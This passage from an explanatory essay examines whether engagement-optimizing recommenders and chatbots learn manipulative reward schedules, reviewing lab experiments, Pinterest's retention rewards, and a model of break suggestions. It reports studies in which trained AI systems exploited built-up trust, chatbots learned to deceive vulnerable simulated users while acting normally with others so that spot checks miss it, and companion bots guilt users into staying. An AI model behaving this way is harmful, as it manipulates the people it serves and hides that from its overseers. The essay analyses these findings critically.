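The experiment measured which square people chose, not how long they would have played or whether they enjoyed it. The tactics also depended on an accurate model of the player. The program trained on human choices got a simple learning algorithm to choose the target only 55.2% of the time, and a program trained against that algorithm got the imitation humans to choose it only 58.1% of the time. A large platform would have far more data on its users than Dezfouli and colleagues had on their participants, but its users can also close the app.

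In another experiment, the program learned to build trust and then exploit it. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them. The investment tripled, and the program decided how much of the tripled amount to give back. A version trained to maximize its own earnings repaid generously at first, especially to people who had invested little, then cut its repayments sharply and gave nothing back in the last round. Another version, trained to make both sides' earnings equal, repaid more and left a smaller gap between their earnings. The same learning method can therefore produce good or bad treatment of people, depending on the goal it is given.

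### The regular schedule that won a competition

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice could influence people better than psychological rules of thumb. The competition used the same kind of game, with 100 choices and 25 one-cent rewards for each option. Researchers could enter either a fixed schedule or a program that responded to the player's choices. The organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

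*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the winning program got players to choose the target 69.8% of the time. It was almost exactly as effective as Dezfouli's program, but people had written its rules by hand. The competition therefore helps show which reward schedules work, but it is not evidence that machines discover them. The table gives the basic pattern for a player who stayed with the target.

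| Choices | When the target paid |
|---|---|
| 1–11 | Every 2nd click |
| 12–25 | Every 3rd click |
| 26–40 | Every 4th click |
| 41–60 | Every 5th click |
| 61–80 | Every 4th click |
| 81–100 | Every 3rd click |

These rewards were intermittent but predictable, more like the fixed-ratio schedules Skinner used with some of his pigeons than like a slot machine. If a player tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they returned to the target. The program mostly placed the other option's rewards where a player who stuck with the target would miss them, and left any remaining ones until the end.

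According to *Behind RaCaS*, the winning team's own account, colleagues who tested the team's earlier schedules kept saying they had worked out the logic, so the team decided to give players a pattern to work out. Its best fixed schedule, which put the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the others, had achieved only about 64%.

Following the pattern slightly reduced players' winnings. They won about 25 cents on average, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for everyone else.

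Shani-Narkiss and colleagues conclude that regularity itself attracts people. This is plausible and fits the account of Sharon, the card dealer who liked a slot machine for its certainty. But the program also hid the other option's rewards, so the target seemed more rewarding. A fairer test would hide those rewards the same way for everyone and make the target's rewards regular for some players and irregular for others.

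### What live recommenders have learned

As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that any deployed system has learned an intermittent reward schedule. One could have done so without the public knowing, because companies publish little about their systems and few outsiders could run the necessary tests.

*EOMM* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2017) describes a matchmaking method that pairs players so as to keep as many as possible playing. The researchers used data from an Electronic Arts game to estimate how a player's recent wins, losses and draws affect the chance that they will quit. The method might, for example, give an easier opponent to someone likely to quit after several losses. This would be a learned schedule of wins and losses, but the researchers tested it in simulations, and the paper doesn't show that Electronic Arts used it in a live game.

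The best evidence from a live system concerns what a recommender shows. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. The platform promoted them between 1 and 5 a.m., and only to a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its total use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

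Luo and colleagues think the recommender had little evidence that some users would watch celebrity videos because it had rarely shown them any. In their view, the campaign's sleep reminders provided that evidence, and the recommender then showed these users more celebrity content.

The rise during the campaign is weak evidence that the recommender had learned, because people may have stayed up simply to watch the celebrities. The lasting increase is better evidence. But the recommender had learned which videos to show, not when to reward people, and users may have enjoyed the new videos more than the old ones. Some may also have slept less, which the campaign had tried to prevent.

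The result matters for rules that require platforms to remind users to take breaks, because a reminder that looks like a video can produce viewing data that trains the feed. A plain message that stops the feed would avoid this problem.

Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images, has described its own system in unusual detail. Its staff want people to keep coming back, but return visits are too infrequent and come too late to show which recommendation led to them. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for behaviour on a single day that predicts whether someone will return.

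In one study of people who had used Pinterest on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% used it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. Given one person from this 4% and one from the rest, a model correctly identified which was which 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

People who saved images or explored related ones in depth were more likely to become regular users. People who clicked a lot or looked briefly at many topics were less likely to, although they had appeared more likely to before the researchers accounted for how many images people had seen.

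The system now rewards a recommendation for actions that follow it in the same session, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, and gives more weight to those that come sooner:

Reward = sum of (value of each action × *γ*^(steps after the recommendation − 1))

If a save counts as 1 and *γ* is 0.9, saves two and five steps later give a reward of 0.9 + 0.66, or 1.56. The system also penalizes images that people open and quickly abandon, because those who close an image within a second are more likely to leave the app. Pinterest says the method improved both engagement and retention in its tests, and it uses the method in its home feed, related images, search and notifications.

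A feed designed like a slot machine, with many quick disappointments and an occasional prize, would probably do badly under this system. Saving an image is also a better sign of liking it than clicking on it. But the system rewards long explorations, which Wang and colleagues call a "rabbit hole", and the reward does not distinguish between someone who is glad to return and someone who is trying to stop. Staff decided which actions to reward, and software chooses the images.

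### Chatbots trained for engagement or approval

A chatbot is more likely than a feed to produce a tactic that nobody supplied, because it writes its own messages, while a feed can only rearrange what other people have made.

Chai, whose app lets people talk to chatbot characters, has used engagement to decide what its chatbots say. Irvine and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained a scoring model on signs that users were engaged. The chatbot then drafted several replies and sent the one with the highest score. In tests on real users, conversations got longer and more people came back. Those replies might have scored highest because they were funnier, were more flattering or made it harder to stop chatting, and conversation length can't show which.

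In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, and some learned to manipulate or deceive those users. When only a few users were vulnerable to this, the chatbots could learn to recognize them and behave normally with everyone else. A company could easily miss this, because if a chatbot manipulated one user in 50, a check of 20 random users would have a 67% chance of finding no manipulation.

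That experiment is evidence that training can produce manipulation no one asked for, though the chatbots had presumably been trained on human writing about manipulation. It is less relevant to compulsive use because the simulated users gave approval but did not decide how long to stay. Approval is usually a better measure of liking than time spent, but a chatbot that maximizes approval may still tell people what they want to hear.

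In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined how companion chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. Some replies made the user feel guilty or hinted at something they would miss. In experiments, replies like these kept people chatting longer, and curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did. This is some of the most direct evidence that a chatbot can prolong use without making it more pleasant.

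The study doesn't show that the chatbots learned the tactic from engagement data. Staff might have told a character to be clingy, or the chatbot might have imitated clingy characters in fiction. To find out, researchers would need to compare the same chatbot before and after training for engagement. A few more messages after a goodbye also fall far short of compulsive use, although the effect could add up if it happened every night.

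### Why an optimizer might not copy a slot machine

A recommender that maximizes only the next click should show the posts it predicts the user is most likely to click, without holding good ones back. Its feed will still be uneven, because its predictions are often wrong and because many recommenders show unfamiliar posts to learn more about a user's tastes. As the predictions improve, the feed should become more reliably rewarding and less like a slot machine, and under Kleinberg's model it could also become harder to leave.

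A system that optimizes long-term engagement might suggest that people take breaks. In *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) assume that good recommendations make people visit more often, but that viewing uses up their interest, which recovers with rest. They model this with equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. A platform that shows too much can exhaust its users' interest, much as predators can run short of food by eating too many prey.

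Let *λ* be how often someone asks for content and *z* their interest, from 0 to 1. The platform answers a share *b* of these requests with a suggestion to take a break. Over time, the equations settle at:

Interest: *z* = *α*/(*β*(1 − *b*))

Requests: *λ* = *m*(1 − *z*)/(1 − *b*)

Here *α* is how fast the habit of visiting fades, *β* is how strongly good content reinforces it, and *m* depends on how fast interest recovers and how quickly viewing uses it up. Suppose *β* is four times *α*, and *m* is 20 requests a day.

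| Share of requests answered with a break | Interest | Requests a day | Items shown a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 15 | 15 |
| Half | 0.50 | 20 | 10 |

With breaks, this user comes back more often but sees a third fewer items. Suggesting breaks would therefore help a platform that measured success by requests, but not one that measured it by items viewed. Breaks raise the number of requests only if *β* is more than twice *α*, so they wouldn't help a platform whose content was only mildly appealing.

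Saig and Rosenfeld tested their method on simulated users based on two real datasets, and it did much better than methods that optimized only for the short term. They did not test it on a live platform. In their model, a break reduces use at first and helps only once interest has recovered, so a company that judged the breaks by a week of data might drop them.
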